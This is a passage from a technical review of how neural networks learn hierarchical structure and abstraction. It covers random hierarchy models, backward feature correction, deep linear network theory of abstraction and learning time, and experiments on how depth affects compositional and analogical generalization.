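where f_k(x) is the layer's activations for string x, P_l x is the same string after the swaps, y is an unrelated string, and the brackets denote averages. A value of 1 means that a swap changes the activations as much as a completely different string would, and 0 means that it changes nothing. The test is stricter than a probe, which could read X from a layer that still distinguishes ab from bc.

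Cagnetta and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks on a grammar with n_c = m = v = 8, L = 3 and s = 2. With enough training examples, level-l swaps stopped affecting the activations from layer l + 1 onward. For example, level-1 swaps no longer affected the activations in layer 2 or later layers.

The first layer lags because a single linear transformation generally can't merge synonyms. Suppose a linear map scores each pair in the small grammar by adding a number for its first letter to a number for its second. If ab must score the same as bc, aa the same as cb, and ba the same as cc, then aa and ba must also score the same, so the map can't distinguish Y from Z.

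The levels appeared at different layers but all at the same training-set size, about 4,096 of the 16.8 million possible strings. Test error fell at that size too. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, added blanks between the symbols, so that small shifts in position didn't change the class. Networks became insensitive to these shifts and to synonym swaps at the same training-set size.

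### Why the lowest level sets the requirement

Synonyms can be found by counting. In the small grammar, the first pair of visible symbols predicts the class as follows:

| First pair | Hidden symbol | Share of strings in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ab or bc | X | 100% |
| aa or cb | Y | 50% |
| ba or cc | Z | 0% |

Pairs with the same share are synonyms, so someone who knew only the strings and their classes could group the pairs correctly. In a larger grammar the shares differ less, and it takes more examples to tell them apart.

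Cagnetta and colleagues calculated how many. In the grammar with n_c = m = v = 8 and L = 3, three successive choices among 8 expansions lead from a class to the visible pair at a given position. There are therefore 8³ = 512 routes to mv = 64 possible pairs, or 8 routes per pair on average. Because the rules are random, the number for each pair varies by about √8, or 35% of the average. This variation is the signal that distinguishes pairs that are not synonyms.

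A training set of P examples contains about P/(n_c m v) = P/512 strings that belong to a given class and have a given pair at that position. The relative sampling noise is therefore about 1/√(P/512). It equals the signal when P/512 = 8, so P = 4,096. In general,

P/(n_c m v) = m^L/(mv), so P = n_c m^L.

This version of the argument treats the routes as independent, but the formula closely matched experiments with various values of n_c, m, v and L.

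The same calculation explains why the levels appear together. Once a network has grouped the visible pairs into hidden symbols, the remaining grammar has one fewer level and requires only n_c m^(L−1) = 512 examples. The level above then requires only 64. A training set large enough for the lowest level is therefore more than large enough for the others.

Grouping synonyms also shortens the input. In this grammar, 8 visible symbols become 4 hidden ones, then 2, then a class. A network with one hidden layer can't repeat the grouping level by level. In experiments with two-level grammars, Cagnetta and colleagues found that such networks had to train on a substantial fraction of all possible strings, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length.

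More layers help only under certain conditions. Deep networks also needed exponentially many examples in the lazy regime, where features barely change during training. They needed as many when Cagnetta and colleagues chose the rules so that every pair was equally common in every class, because pair counts then can't be used to tell the classes apart. With two classes, two symbols and two expansions, this is the parity task, in which a network judges whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The two-bit "same or different" problem is its shortest version.

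### Learning without labels

Language models mostly learn by predicting missing or upcoming tokens in unlabelled text. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) compares this kind of training with learning from labels. In the paper's theory, each unlearned rule between a set of synonyms and what the network has to predict multiplies the number of examples needed to group the synonyms by a factor of m.

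A class label is at the top of the tree, farthest from the visible pairs. A masked visible symbol is at the bottom, so a network that has to predict it can group the nearby visible pairs most easily. The network can then use their hidden symbols as context for the next level, but each higher level is farther from the masked symbol and needs m times as many examples as the level below. Grouping the synonyms at level l takes about v·m^(l+2) examples.

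The grammar with n_c = m = v = 8 can't illustrate this, because it generates every possible string equally often, so unlabelled strings contain no pattern. The table instead uses n_c = v = 8, m = 4, s = 2 and L = 4, and omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| Synonyms to group | Predicting the class | Predicting masked symbols | Predicting the network's own activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 2,048 | 512 | 512 |
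| Level 2 | 512 | 2,048 | 512 |
| Level 3 | 128 | 8,192 | 512 |
| Level 4 | 32 | needs labels | needs labels |

The last column describes methods such as data2vec, which trains one copy of a network to predict the activations of a second copy. The first copy receives a partly masked string, while the second receives the whole string and has weights that slowly follow the first copy's. Once the second copy encodes the level-1 hidden symbols, they become part of the first copy's prediction target. The next level is then as close to that target as level 1 was to the original one, so every level takes about v·m³ examples.

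Korchinski and colleagues proved this figure for a clustering algorithm. For data2vec, they rely on further assumptions and on experiments. In a synonym-swap test on a four-level grammar, data2vec networks began to group synonyms at levels 1, 2 and 3 after about the same number of examples.

In this theory, a level's height and the length of string it covers are not enough to determine when a network learns it. A level-3 pair always covers eight visible symbols, but it takes fewer examples to learn than a level-1 pair in one column, more in another and the same number in the third. This fits the finding that new training labels changed the order in which HuBERT learned the levels of speech.

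*How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) tested learning without labels on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from examples and can then generate new ones from pure noise. The researchers trained the models on strings from a random hierarchy model, had them generate 1,024 new strings, and checked which levels' rules these strings obeyed. Models trained on few strings obeyed only the low-level rules. The number of examples needed to obey the rules at level l grew roughly as m^(l+1). A model needs that many to group the level below, which it has to do before it can combine the resulting symbols correctly.

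A similar progression appeared in real data. After about a billion training tokens, a text model could put neighboring words together, but its sentences were incoherent. After 10 billion tokens, it could relate words that were farther apart. An image model was evaluated by comparing the activations that generated and real photographs produced in a separate, already trained ResNet-18. The difference shrank first at the ResNet's early layers and later at its deeper ones. These results show that coherence spreads over longer distances during training, but they can't confirm that models learn one level at a time, because real text and images have no known tree to check each level against.

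### Training examples and training steps

The results on labelled data compare separate networks after training, each trained on a different number of examples. They don't show the order in which levels emerge within one training run. Levels that become learnable at the same training-set size could still emerge one after another.

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, found such a sequence in four-layer transformers trained on 16-symbol strings. Their grammar also had four levels, but its rules were not equally likely. Throughout training, they compared the network's predictions with those of an exact algorithm, run in versions that ignored different amounts of the tree's structure. The predictions first matched a version that treated the visible symbols as separate clues to the class, then versions that accounted for relations within larger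 and larger blocks.

This happened even when the network learned from class labels, although the steps were clearer when it predicted masked symbols. Training took about 10 passes through the data with labels and about 1,000 with masked symbols. Both results concern the order in which the network's output changes, so they don't show when each layer learned its part.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues also trained probes on the finished masked-symbol model to predict the hidden symbols above each visible one. Probes on the first layer accurately predicted the level just above the visible symbols, and probes on each later layer could predict about one more level. Because the probes had two layers, they could have learned some of the structure themselves, but they all used the same training examples, so this can't easily explain the differences between the model's layers.

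For diffusion models, the number of steps needed to learn a level is proportional to the number of examples it requires, provided that the training set is large enough. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained a model on only 1,024 strings from a five-level grammar that required about 10,000. Errors at levels 1 and 2 fell in sequence. Errors at levels 4 and 5 stayed high until the model began to reproduce its training strings, so more steps didn't make up for the missing examples.

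The model began copying after a number of steps proportional to the size of its training set, as did models trained on real images and text. Generalization therefore came before memorization, the reverse of grokking. If researchers had recorded only when the strings became valid at level 5, they would have mistaken the start of copying for the moment the model learned a high-level rule.

When every step uses fresh examples, the number of examples equals the number of steps times the batch size, and a model can't copy a string it has seen only once. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues found that models learned low-level rules first in this setting too.

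### Learning from the input upward

Each layer might learn one level of the hierarchy from the layer below and then need no further change. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that this can work for the random hierarchy model.

They train a convolutional network one layer at a time, starting at the input. Each layer learns, independently of later layers, to predict the class from the first group of s symbols at its level. In the small grammar, the first layer would learn to output the class probabilities (1, 0) for ab and bc, (½, ½) for aa and cb, and (0, 1) for ba and cc. Synonyms thus get the same output, even though the network is never given X, Y or Z. A fixed nonlinear function then spreads the different outputs apart, and the next layer repeats the procedure on them.

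Most of the proof shows that small errors don't build up from layer to layer. The total number of examples is about m^L, ignoring smaller factors, which agrees with the earlier estimate. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples is still a conjecture.

Ren and colleagues describe three conditions under which layers can be chained in this way:

- The output correlates with the low-level features, so the first layer can learn something before the later ones have learned anything.
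- The training signal is clean, meaning that a low layer doesn't distort its features by trying to fit the high-level part of the task.
- Fitting the signal leads the layer to features that later layers can reuse.

The proof also assumes that the network's layout matches the tree and that every symbol has m expansions, none of them shared with another symbol. It further assumes that no valid group of symbols is too rare and that groups that are not synonyms differ enough in their class probabilities. Ren and colleagues present the three conditions as sufficient, not necessary. The proof doesn't show that a network follows this sequence when all its layers train together, as they normally do.

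### When later layers repair earlier ones

The second condition can fail. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, give the example of a network that has to learn the function

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

Ideally, the lower part of the network would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and the upper part would use the result to build the second term. But if the lower part trains alone, it fits the whole function as closely as it can. It might learn (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which mixes x₃ into a feature that should not contain it. If this part is then frozen, the layers above must use the wrong feature.

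When all the layers train together, the upper part gradually learns the second term. That term then contributes less to the remaining error, so the lower part can no longer reduce the error by approximating it, and its feature moves back toward x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction.

Their theorem limits how wrong a lower layer's features can be. Let α_j be the weight with which layer j contributes to the target function. If the first l layers together predict the target with error ε, the mean squared error of the features at a lower layer j is at most about

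(α_(l+1)² + ε²) / α_j².

Suppose three successive layers have weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and ε is negligible. Training only the first layer limits its feature error to about 0.01. Once the second layer has also learned its part, the limit falls to about 0.0001, so the first layer can improve because a later one has learned.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The target must be a layered network of the same kind, whose units square their inputs. Each layer must contribute much less than the one before, and some connections must skip layers. The inputs must follow a Gaussian or similarly regular distribution. The number of layers must grow more slowly than log log d, where d is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, log log d is only about 2.6. Training uses a modified form of gradient descent.

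Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of the same process in ordinary image networks. They trained only the first layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, for 80 epochs, until its filters stopped improving. They then trained all the layers together for another 120 epochs, and the first layer's filters improved again. In moderately wide VGG and residual networks, training one layer at a time stopped raising test accuracy after about three layers, while joint training benefited from more layers.

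These experiments suggest that image labels don't provide a clean enough signal for simple chaining. The signal is clean in the random hierarchy model because, once X is given, the choice between ab and bc doesn't affect the class or the rest of the string. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference between the two theories to this condition.

Backward correction is compatible with the finding that layers near the input converge first, since later layers may have improved them before they settled. With chaining, a layer's probe accuracy should reach its final value before the next layer learns its level, whereas with backward correction it could rise again afterwards. A second rise alone wouldn't prove that the later layer caused it, because the earlier layer might have kept learning on its own. Researchers could test this by freezing the later layer just before the second rise and checking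 whether the rise still occurs.

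## What does theory predict about depth, abstraction and learning time?

In theory, a deeper network should end training with a more abstract representation of a simple concept if its training targets are more abstract than its inputs. Whether it learns the concept in fewer or more steps than a shallower one depends mainly on its starting weights and on how the learning rate changes with depth. These predictions come from deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear functions. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but its layers learn together, so the number of layers still affects how it learns. Under some simplifying assumptions, the equations describing its training can be solved exactly.

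### A score for abstraction

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider items with two properties, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). At a given layer, they average the activations for each of the four kinds of item. Subtracting the average for red circles from the average for red squares gives u_red, the direction that encodes shape among red items. Blue items give a second direction, u_blue. The abstraction score is the cosine similarity of the two:

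α = (u_red · u_blue) / (|u_red| |u_blue|).

A score of 1 means the layer encodes shape along the same direction for both colours. At 0 the two directions are perpendicular, and below 0 they partly oppose each other.

The score predicts how well a probe carries over from one context to another. If a probe learns its direction from red items alone, its error on blue items is approximately

error ≈ Φ(−mα), with m = |u_blue| / (2σ),

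where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of blue items of one shape along the probe's direction. With m = 2, the error is 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0. The formula assumes that the probe's scores are roughly normally distributed. It also places the boundary midway between the average blue square and the average blue circle, so the probe needs some information about blue items.

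A probe trained on both colours can be accurate even when the abstraction score is low. If m = 4, the noise is equal in all directions and α = 0, the best probe trained on both colours is right 99.8% of the time, while a probe trained only on red items does no better than chance on blue ones. Ordinary probe accuracy can therefore reach its ceiling long before the abstraction score does.

### Signal and interaction

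Let s be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. The four average activations then have the form

μ(s, c) = μ₀ + s μ_S + c μ_C + sc μ_SC.

The shape direction is 2(μ_S + μ_SC) for red items and 2(μ_S − μ_SC) for blue ones. Yang and colleagues call μ_S the signal, because it is common to both colours. The interaction, μ_SC, makes the shape direction depend on colour, so for the purpose of reading shape they treat it as noise. If the two are perpendicular,

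α = (|μ_S|² − |μ_SC|²) / (|μ_S|² + |μ_SC|²).

For example, a signal of length 3 and an interaction of length 1 give α = 0.8.

The theory describes the strengths of these components, λ_S and λ_SC, which are proportional to the components' squared lengths. The abstraction score is α = (R − 1)/(R + 1), where R = λ_S/λ_SC, so it rises when the signal strength λ_S grows by a larger factor than the interaction strength λ_SC.

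### What the theory assumes

The network has L hidden layers and a linear readout. Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large readout weights, and a larger constant γ means a weaker penalty. To get exact solutions, Yang and colleagues also assume symmetric data, in which the four kinds of item are equally common and the components in the formula above are perpendicular to one another in both the inputs and the targets. Each component then grows independently.

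They also assume that the readout is always optimal for the current activations, as if it learned much faster than the rest of the network. In simulations with 12 random seeds, they compared this with ordinary training, in which all the weights had the same learning rate. With the ideal readout, the loss fell faster at first and abstraction peaked early. Later in training, the two versions became similar. The assumption is therefore least reliable at the start, when most of a delay in learning would occur.

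For networks with several hidden layers, the theory assumes that the layers are balanced, meaning every hidden layer multiplies a given component by the same factor, or gain. Yang and colleagues prove that layers balanced at the start stay balanced if they share a learning rate and the updates are very small.

### How abstraction changes with layers and depth

Because the layers are balanced, each one multiplies the ratio R by the same factor. Since arctanh α is half the natural logarithm of R, it changes by the same amount at each layer. The law of data separation in image classifiers has a similar form.

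At the end of training, the readout accounts for one more equal step, from the last hidden layer to the target. There are then L + 1 steps between input and target, and the last hidden layer has completed L of them:

arctanh α_last = (1/(L + 1)) arctanh α_input + (L/(L + 1)) arctanh α_target.

Suppose the abstraction score is 0.2 for the inputs and 0.9 for the targets, so the ratio R is 1.5 for the inputs and 19 for the targets. In a network with one hidden layer, R is 5.3 at that layer, which corresponds to an abstraction score of 0.68. The table shows the results for three network depths.

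| Hidden layers | Score at the first hidden layer | Score at the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

Adding layers makes the last hidden layer more abstract but the first one less abstract. Comparing networks at the same layer index would therefore make the deeper one look less abstract. It looks more abstract when they are compared at the same fraction of their depth. Halfway through the network, the score is 0.56 with two hidden layers and 0.65 with eight.

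The benefit shrinks with each added layer and depends on the inputs and targets. If the inputs are more abstract than the targets, extra layers lower the final score. If the targets contain no interaction, as when a network has one clean output for shape and another for colour, the final score is 1 for any number of hidden layers. Depth affects the final score only when the targets mix the two properties. Yang and colleagues suggest that this can happen in next-token prediction, where the targets are noisy.

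### Why abstraction can rise and then fall

With one hidden layer, the strength of a component changes according to

dλ/dt = 2γxyλ / (1 + γλ)²,

where x is the component's strength in the inputs and y its strength in the targets. While γλ is small, the component grows exponentially at the rate 2γxy. Once γλ is large, growth slows and λ increases only as the square root of time.

If xy is larger for the signal than for the interaction, the signal grows faster at first and the abstraction score rises. The signal then slows down while the interaction is still growing quickly, so the interaction partly catches up. Yang and colleagues prove that if the targets contain some interaction, a score that starts below its final value rises above it, peaks once and then falls back.

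The final score depends only on the data, but the height of the peak also depends on the initial weights. In one of their simulations, the inputs scored about 0.44 and the targets about 0.85, which gives a final score of 0.70. If the hidden layer starts with the same ratio of signal to interaction as the inputs, their formulas give a peak of 0.71 when γλ_S starts at 10, 0.84 when it starts at 1, and 0.97 when it starts at 0.1. As the starting strength approaches zero, which is the rich regime, the peak approaches 1 and abstraction stays near it for longer. That time grows only logarithmically, so each tenfold reduction in starting strength adds about the same number of steps.

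The abstraction score compares directions and ignores lengths, so with very small initial weights it can come close to 1 while both components are still too weak to reduce the error much. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network has learned its task. The signal keeps growing even when the score later falls, so the fall doesn't mean that the network is losing the concept.

### How long learning takes

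For L balanced hidden layers, Yang and colleagues derive

dλ/dt = 2Lγ y x^(1/L) λ^(2 − 1/L) / (1 + γλ)²,

where λ is the strength of a component at the last hidden layer. They solve this equation, but they don't use it to compare learning times across network depths. The comparison that follows is not from their paper.

Let u be the gain of each layer. Strength is a squared length, so λ = x u^(2L). Substituting this into the equation, and treating 1 + γλ as 1 while γλ is small, gives

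du/dt = c u^(2L−1), with c = γxy.

The time needed to go from a gain of u₀ to u₁ is ln(u₁/u₀)/c for one hidden layer. For more layers it is

(u₀^(−(2L−2)) − u₁^(−(2L−2))) / ((2L − 2)c).

The table gives these times in units of 1/c. The last two columns keep the whole network's starting point the same instead of each layer's. The total gain, u^L, goes from 0.25 to 1 in both, and in the last column the learning rate also shrinks in proportion to 1/L.

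| Hidden layers | Layer gain 0.5 to 1 | Layer gain 1 to 1.5 | Total gain 0.25 to 1 | Total gain 0.25 to 1, smaller learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.28 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 102 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 5.4 |

Depth delays learning when each layer starts with a small gain and speeds it up when each layer starts with a gain of 1 or more. This is because the update to each layer depends on the product of the other layers' gains, which makes the update tiny when those gains are below 1 and large when they are above 1.

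Much of the long delay in the second column comes from starting with a smaller total gain. Six layers with a gain of 0.5 each have a total gain of only 1/64. If the total gain starts at 0.25 for every depth, the deeper networks learn about as fast as the shallow ones, or faster. But deeper networks often need a smaller learning rate to stay stable. If the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/L, depth delays learning again, but only up to a point. The time in the last column would approach 7.5 as the number of layers grows.

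These times apply only while γλ is small. With six layers, a gain of 1.5 multiplies a component's strength by about 130, so the approximation holds only if γx is far below 1/130. Outside that range, the full equation gives slower growth.

Depth also widens the gap between fast and slow components. Suppose c is half as large for the interaction as for the signal, every gain starts at 0.5, and the abstraction score of the inputs is 0.2. When the signal's gain reaches 1, the score at the last hidden layer is 0.5 in a network with one hidden layer and 0.99 in a network with four. The deeper network takes about 15 times as long to reach that point, but it has learned almost none of the interaction by then. According to these equations, a deeper network can learn a concept later but in a more abstract form.

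### Other theories of deep linear networks

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) had already studied how depth affects learning time. In their networks, the readout learns at the same rate as the other layers. For a network with D weight matrices, the overall strength a of a component follows

τ da/dt = D a^(2 − 2/D) (s − a),

where s is its target strength and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. At a fixed learning rate, the number of steps falls toward zero as D grows. Saxe and colleagues point out that this isn't achievable in practice, because the largest stable learning rate shrinks roughly as 1/D. With the best learning rate for each depth, an infinitely deep network is slower than a shallow one by a finite number of steps.

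A finite delay can still be long. With s = 1 and a learning rate of 1/D, a component that starts at a strength of 0.1 reaches half its target after 2.2 units of time with two matrices and after 10.2 with infinitely many. If it starts at 0.001, the times are 6.9 and about 1,005. Weak initial weights therefore delay learning far more in a deep network than in a shallow one, as in the calculation based on balanced layers.

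Saxe and colleagues tested the prediction on handwritten digits with linear networks of 3 to 100 layers, including the input and output layers. At each depth, they tried 20 learning rates and kept the one that trained the network fastest. Learning time levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell in proportion to 1/depth.

These networks started from specially aligned weights. With ordinary random weights, learning time grew with depth, even though the weights were scaled to preserve the average size of the activations. Multiplying many random matrices shrinks most directions to almost nothing and greatly stretches a few, so most of the error signal never reaches the early layers. When Saxe and colleagues started each layer from a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths, learning time no longer grew with depth.

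The delay can be much worse, with the number of training steps growing exponentially with depth. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) proves this for networks with a single number as the weight in each layer, given standard random starting weights and mild conditions on the loss. The same happens when every weight starts near 1 but the target is negative. One weight then has to change sign, and before it does, the product of the weights becomes so small that training almost stops. Experiments with 25 × 25 matrices suggested that wider networks can have the same problem, at least for some targets. The proof covers plain gradient descent, and Shamir notes that other algorithms or starting weights might avoid the delay.

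Extra layers can also speed up learning for a reason unrelated to abstraction. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018) shows that adding linear layers makes gradient descent move faster along directions it has already taken, much as if it had momentum and an adaptive learning rate. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates this with a regression problem in which the loss is steep at first and flat later. Plain gradient descent needs small steps to stay stable on the steep part, which makes it slow on the flat part. Networks with two or three linear layers learned faster, although they could represent only the same functions as a single layer.

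In residual networks, each layer initially passes its input along almost unchanged, so its gain is near 1. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) analyzed linear networks of this type in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*. When they multiplied what each layer adds by a constant divided by the square root of the number of layers, the training curves approached a fixed shape as depth increased, and the best learning rate hardly changed. Without this scaling, the best learning rate varied by several orders of magnitude. Theory therefore predicts that in a residual network with the right scaling, adding layers beyond a certain depth will barely change learning time.

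### Tests in image networks

Yang and colleagues tested the predictions about abstraction in small residual networks with convolutional layers and nonlinear functions. They used images of red and blue cubes and spheres from 3dshapes, a collection of computer-generated scenes that each contain one object. The object's size and orientation varied, as did the colours of the floor and wall. They added some interaction to the targets because depth should not affect the final score without it.

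They trained networks with 2, 4, 6 and 8 residual blocks for 50 epochs, using 20 random seeds each. The abstraction score at the last block increased with the number of blocks, and within the 8-block networks it increased from block to block, as the theory predicts. In a separate experiment with 2 blocks, larger initial weights lowered the highest score reached during training. The abstraction score also rose and fell in a small convolutional network without residual connections, and it levelled off well below 1.

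The results agree with the theory on the direction of the effects but not their size, and the networks violate most of the theory's assumptions. Networks of all depths trained for the same number of epochs, and abstraction changes during training, so the deeper networks might have scored higher at epoch 50 partly because they were at a different stage of learning. The experiment didn't measure how many steps each network needed to learn the concepts, so it doesn't test the predictions about learning time.

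Yang and colleagues also looked for the increase across layers in recordings from macaque monkeys. They compared abstraction scores in V4, an area in the middle of the visual system, and the inferior temporal cortex, a later area, for two properties of the objects the monkeys saw: whether the object was natural and whether it had limbs or legs. With equal numbers of recording sites, both scores were about 0.68 higher in the later area. In V4, a classifier trained in one context was right only 37–39% of the time in the other, which is consistent with a negative abstraction score. The result supports an increase from earlier to later stages, but it can't show what happens when a system has more stages.

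### Nonlinear functions weaken abstraction

In a nonlinear network, researchers can measure abstraction before or after a layer applies its nonlinear function. For very wide networks with symmetric data, Yang and colleagues prove that

α_after = A · α_before, where A lies between 0 and 1.

The proof covers max(0, x), leaky versions of it, and a smooth S-shaped function. The drop in abstraction can be large. If shape and colour are equally strong before max(0, x) is applied, with no interaction and no other variation, α is exactly 1, and the paper's formula gives 0.47 afterwards. Abstraction can still increase from layer to layer because the next layer's weights can raise it again.

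The activation function also affects learning. With one hidden layer, the S-shaped function gives nearly the same final abstraction score as a linear network. With max(0, x), the final score depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Even when the targets contain no interaction, the score is perfect only if the signal in the inputs is at least as strong as the interaction in them. Yang and colleagues did not extend the exact theory to nonlinear networks with several hidden layers, so the formula for depth has been proved only for linear networks.

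They checked the weakening effect in two large pretrained transformers by replacing the nonlinear function in one layer with a linear one and rerunning the model. The proof doesn't cover these models' nonlinear functions, which are smooth variants of max(0, x). In DINOv3, a 24-layer image model, the change raised or preserved the abstraction score for shape at every layer.

An experiment on Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, covered 18 pairs of languages, with 80 translated word pairs for each, such as "water" and "agua". Each word pair gives a difference vector, which is one word's activations at the last layer minus the other's. The abstraction score for a language pair is the average cosine similarity between its difference vectors. Removing the nonlinear function from the last layer raised the score for all 18 language pairs, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average.

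They then trained probes on half of the word pairs to identify a word's language, and tested them on the other half. Average accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, and accuracy stayed the same or improved for 17 of the 18 language pairs. The effect is consistent but very small. Each test had only 80 words, so the average improvement was less than one word per test, and the one decline, for French and Spanish, was a single word.

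The probes were very accurate even though the abstraction score was only about 0.2. This score compares individual word pairs, while the score for shapes compares averages over many items. If the differences between word pairs are independent noise around a common direction, averaging 40 pairs at a time would raise a similarity of 0.2 to about 0.9. The scores from the two kinds of experiment are therefore not comparable.

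### From properties to relations

Shape, colour and language are properties of single items, while "same" and "grandmother of" relate one item to another. The theory doesn't directly predict how depth affects learning relations like these. It also measures abstraction only across contexts the network has trained on, such as red and blue, not across unseen items.

The theory comes closest to addressing relations when it covers analogies. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the abstraction score is near 1 if the difference between the activations for "king" and "queen" is almost parallel to the difference for "man" and "woman". Adding one difference to a third word's activations would then complete the analogy. But the network in the theory is trained to predict the properties themselves, not to compare two pairs.

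For "same or different", the theory might predict the opposite. Let s be the shape of one item and c the shape of another, each coded as 1 or −1. The product sc is then 1 when the shapes match and −1 when they don't. This product is the interaction, which the theory counts as noise. A linear network can't compute sc from s and c, so it can use the relation only if its inputs already contain sc. A nonlinear function such as max(0, x) can create the interaction, which is how it solves the two-bit problem and also why it lowers the abstraction score for single properties.

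If an earlier nonlinear layer has already made the comparison, later linear layers could amplify the result according to the same growth equation. Depth would then delay learning when the initial gains are small and speed it up when they are large, as it does for a property. This is an inference, and it leaves out the time the network needs to learn the comparison. Tong and Pehlevan have a theory of learning "same or different", but their network has only one hidden layer. Neither theory therefore predicts whether adding layers makes a network learn the relation earlier or later.

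## Do deeper networks learn relations earlier or later in experiments?

Deeper networks learned a rule in fewer training steps in some experiments, and later or not at all in others. Most of these experiments changed something else along with depth, such as the number of weights, or trained every network at the same learning rate even though the best rate can depend on depth.

### An early expectation that depth makes learning harder

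In *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, Bengio (2012) hypothesized that gradient-based training is more likely to get stuck in deeper networks. He also hypothesized that a person learning alone is unlikely to discover highly abstract concepts, because the brain represents them through many successive stages of processing. He suggested that people overcome this difficulty by learning from one another through language.

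The evidence came from networks whose layers all trained together from random starting weights. Their test error rose as researchers added layers, although training error could still be low because the top layers could memorize the examples. Researchers could use more layers before the results got worse if they first trained each layer separately, without labels, on the output of the layer below. Bengio also compared networks by their answers to 10,000 test examples, and no two training runs ended with the same answers. This suggested that training often stops near one of many local minima, settings of the weights that no small change can improve.

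These experiments measured final error, not learning time. Later work also gave reasons to doubt that depth itself was the cause. Saxe and colleagues found that learning time in linear networks stopped growing with depth when they used better starting weights. Residual connections also made it practical to train networks with dozens of layers.

Bengio defined a highly abstract concept as one that can be computed efficiently only in many stages. By this definition, "same" is not very abstract, because one hidden layer can compute it. So the second hypothesis doesn't imply that a relation is hard to learn just because it applies to unseen items.

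Bengio also observed that deep networks are easier to train with hints about what their middle layers should compute. Yao and colleagues' multi-hop experiments are consistent with this, since their model needed far fewer questions when it learned shorter chains first.

### Depth at a fixed number of weights

Adding a layer normally adds weights, and larger language models tend to perform better in general. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) compares transformers of different depths with the same total number of weights, to separate the effect of depth from that of size. It repeats the comparison for totals of 41, 134 and 374 million weights.

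Besides attention, a transformer layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Petty and colleagues kept the attention part the same and made the feed-forward part narrower in deeper models. If each token's vector has d numbers and the feed-forward part has width w, a layer has about

2dw + 4d²

weights. With the usual width of w = 4d, this comes to 12d². A model with twice as many layers can afford only 6d² per layer, which leaves w = d. With three times as many layers, the attention part alone would use up all the weights. This method therefore can't test models much deeper than usual without making them very narrow, and performance started to decline once w fell below d.

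Petty and colleagues trained all the models on web text for a million steps, then for 10,000 steps on each of four tasks that required combining familiar parts in new ways. In one task, COGS, the model translates sentences into a formal notation and might have to handle "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence after seeing it only as a subject.

Deeper models generally did better on new combinations, but most of the gain came from the first few layers. Accuracy levelled off at 4–6 layers on COGS, and at 2–4 layers on a version of COGS with simpler notation and on a task about US geography. Almost all the benefit of depth on COGS was on sentences that put familiar words in new roles. Even the deepest of the largest models failed systematically on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training.

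Petty and colleagues also tested whether deeper models did better only because they had learned more from the web text. For each shallow model, they found an earlier checkpoint of each deeper model that predicted text equally well. Except perhaps at extreme depths, the deeper models reached this level in fewer steps. After further training on COGS from these checkpoints, generalization still improved with depth, up to six layers. Deeper models also did better on new combinations than shallower models with the same error on ordinary COGS examples. These tests used only one run per condition.

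Over this limited range, extra layers helped for reasons other than extra weights. Later work supports the finding that the benefit shrinks as layers are added. Petty and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers removed nearly half the layers of large language models with little loss of performance.

### A model that learns compositions before analogies

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied when a transformer learns to complete analogies. They invented two non-overlapping groups of entities, which we can call a1, a2, a3 and so on, and b1, b2, b3 and so on. Every ordered pair in the first group has a randomly chosen relation label, and the corresponding pair in the second group has the same label, so the two groups have the same structure. For example, if the relation r7 leads from a1 to a2, it also leads from b1 to b2.

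The model trains on three kinds of fact:

- Atomic facts state one relation, such as "a1, r7, a2".
- Compositional facts chain two relations. If r4 leads from a2 to a3, then "a1, r7, r4, a3" is a compositional fact.
- Analogical facts link an entity to its counterpart in the other group, such as "a1, f, b1". The symbol f always has this meaning.

By default, the researchers reserved a tenth of the compositional facts and a tenth of the analogical facts for testing. To complete an unseen fact that starts with "a3, f", the model has to find b3, the entity whose relations in the second group match those of a3 in the first (a1 is to b1 as a3 is to b3). The model has already seen a3 and b3 in other facts, so this is a weaker test of abstraction than one with new entities.

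The standard model had a single layer. It first fitted the training facts, then answered unseen compositions correctly, and learned unseen analogies last. Adding more entities delayed analogies much more than compositions. With only 100 relation labels, the model never learned the analogies, and with 1,000 it learned them and later lost them.

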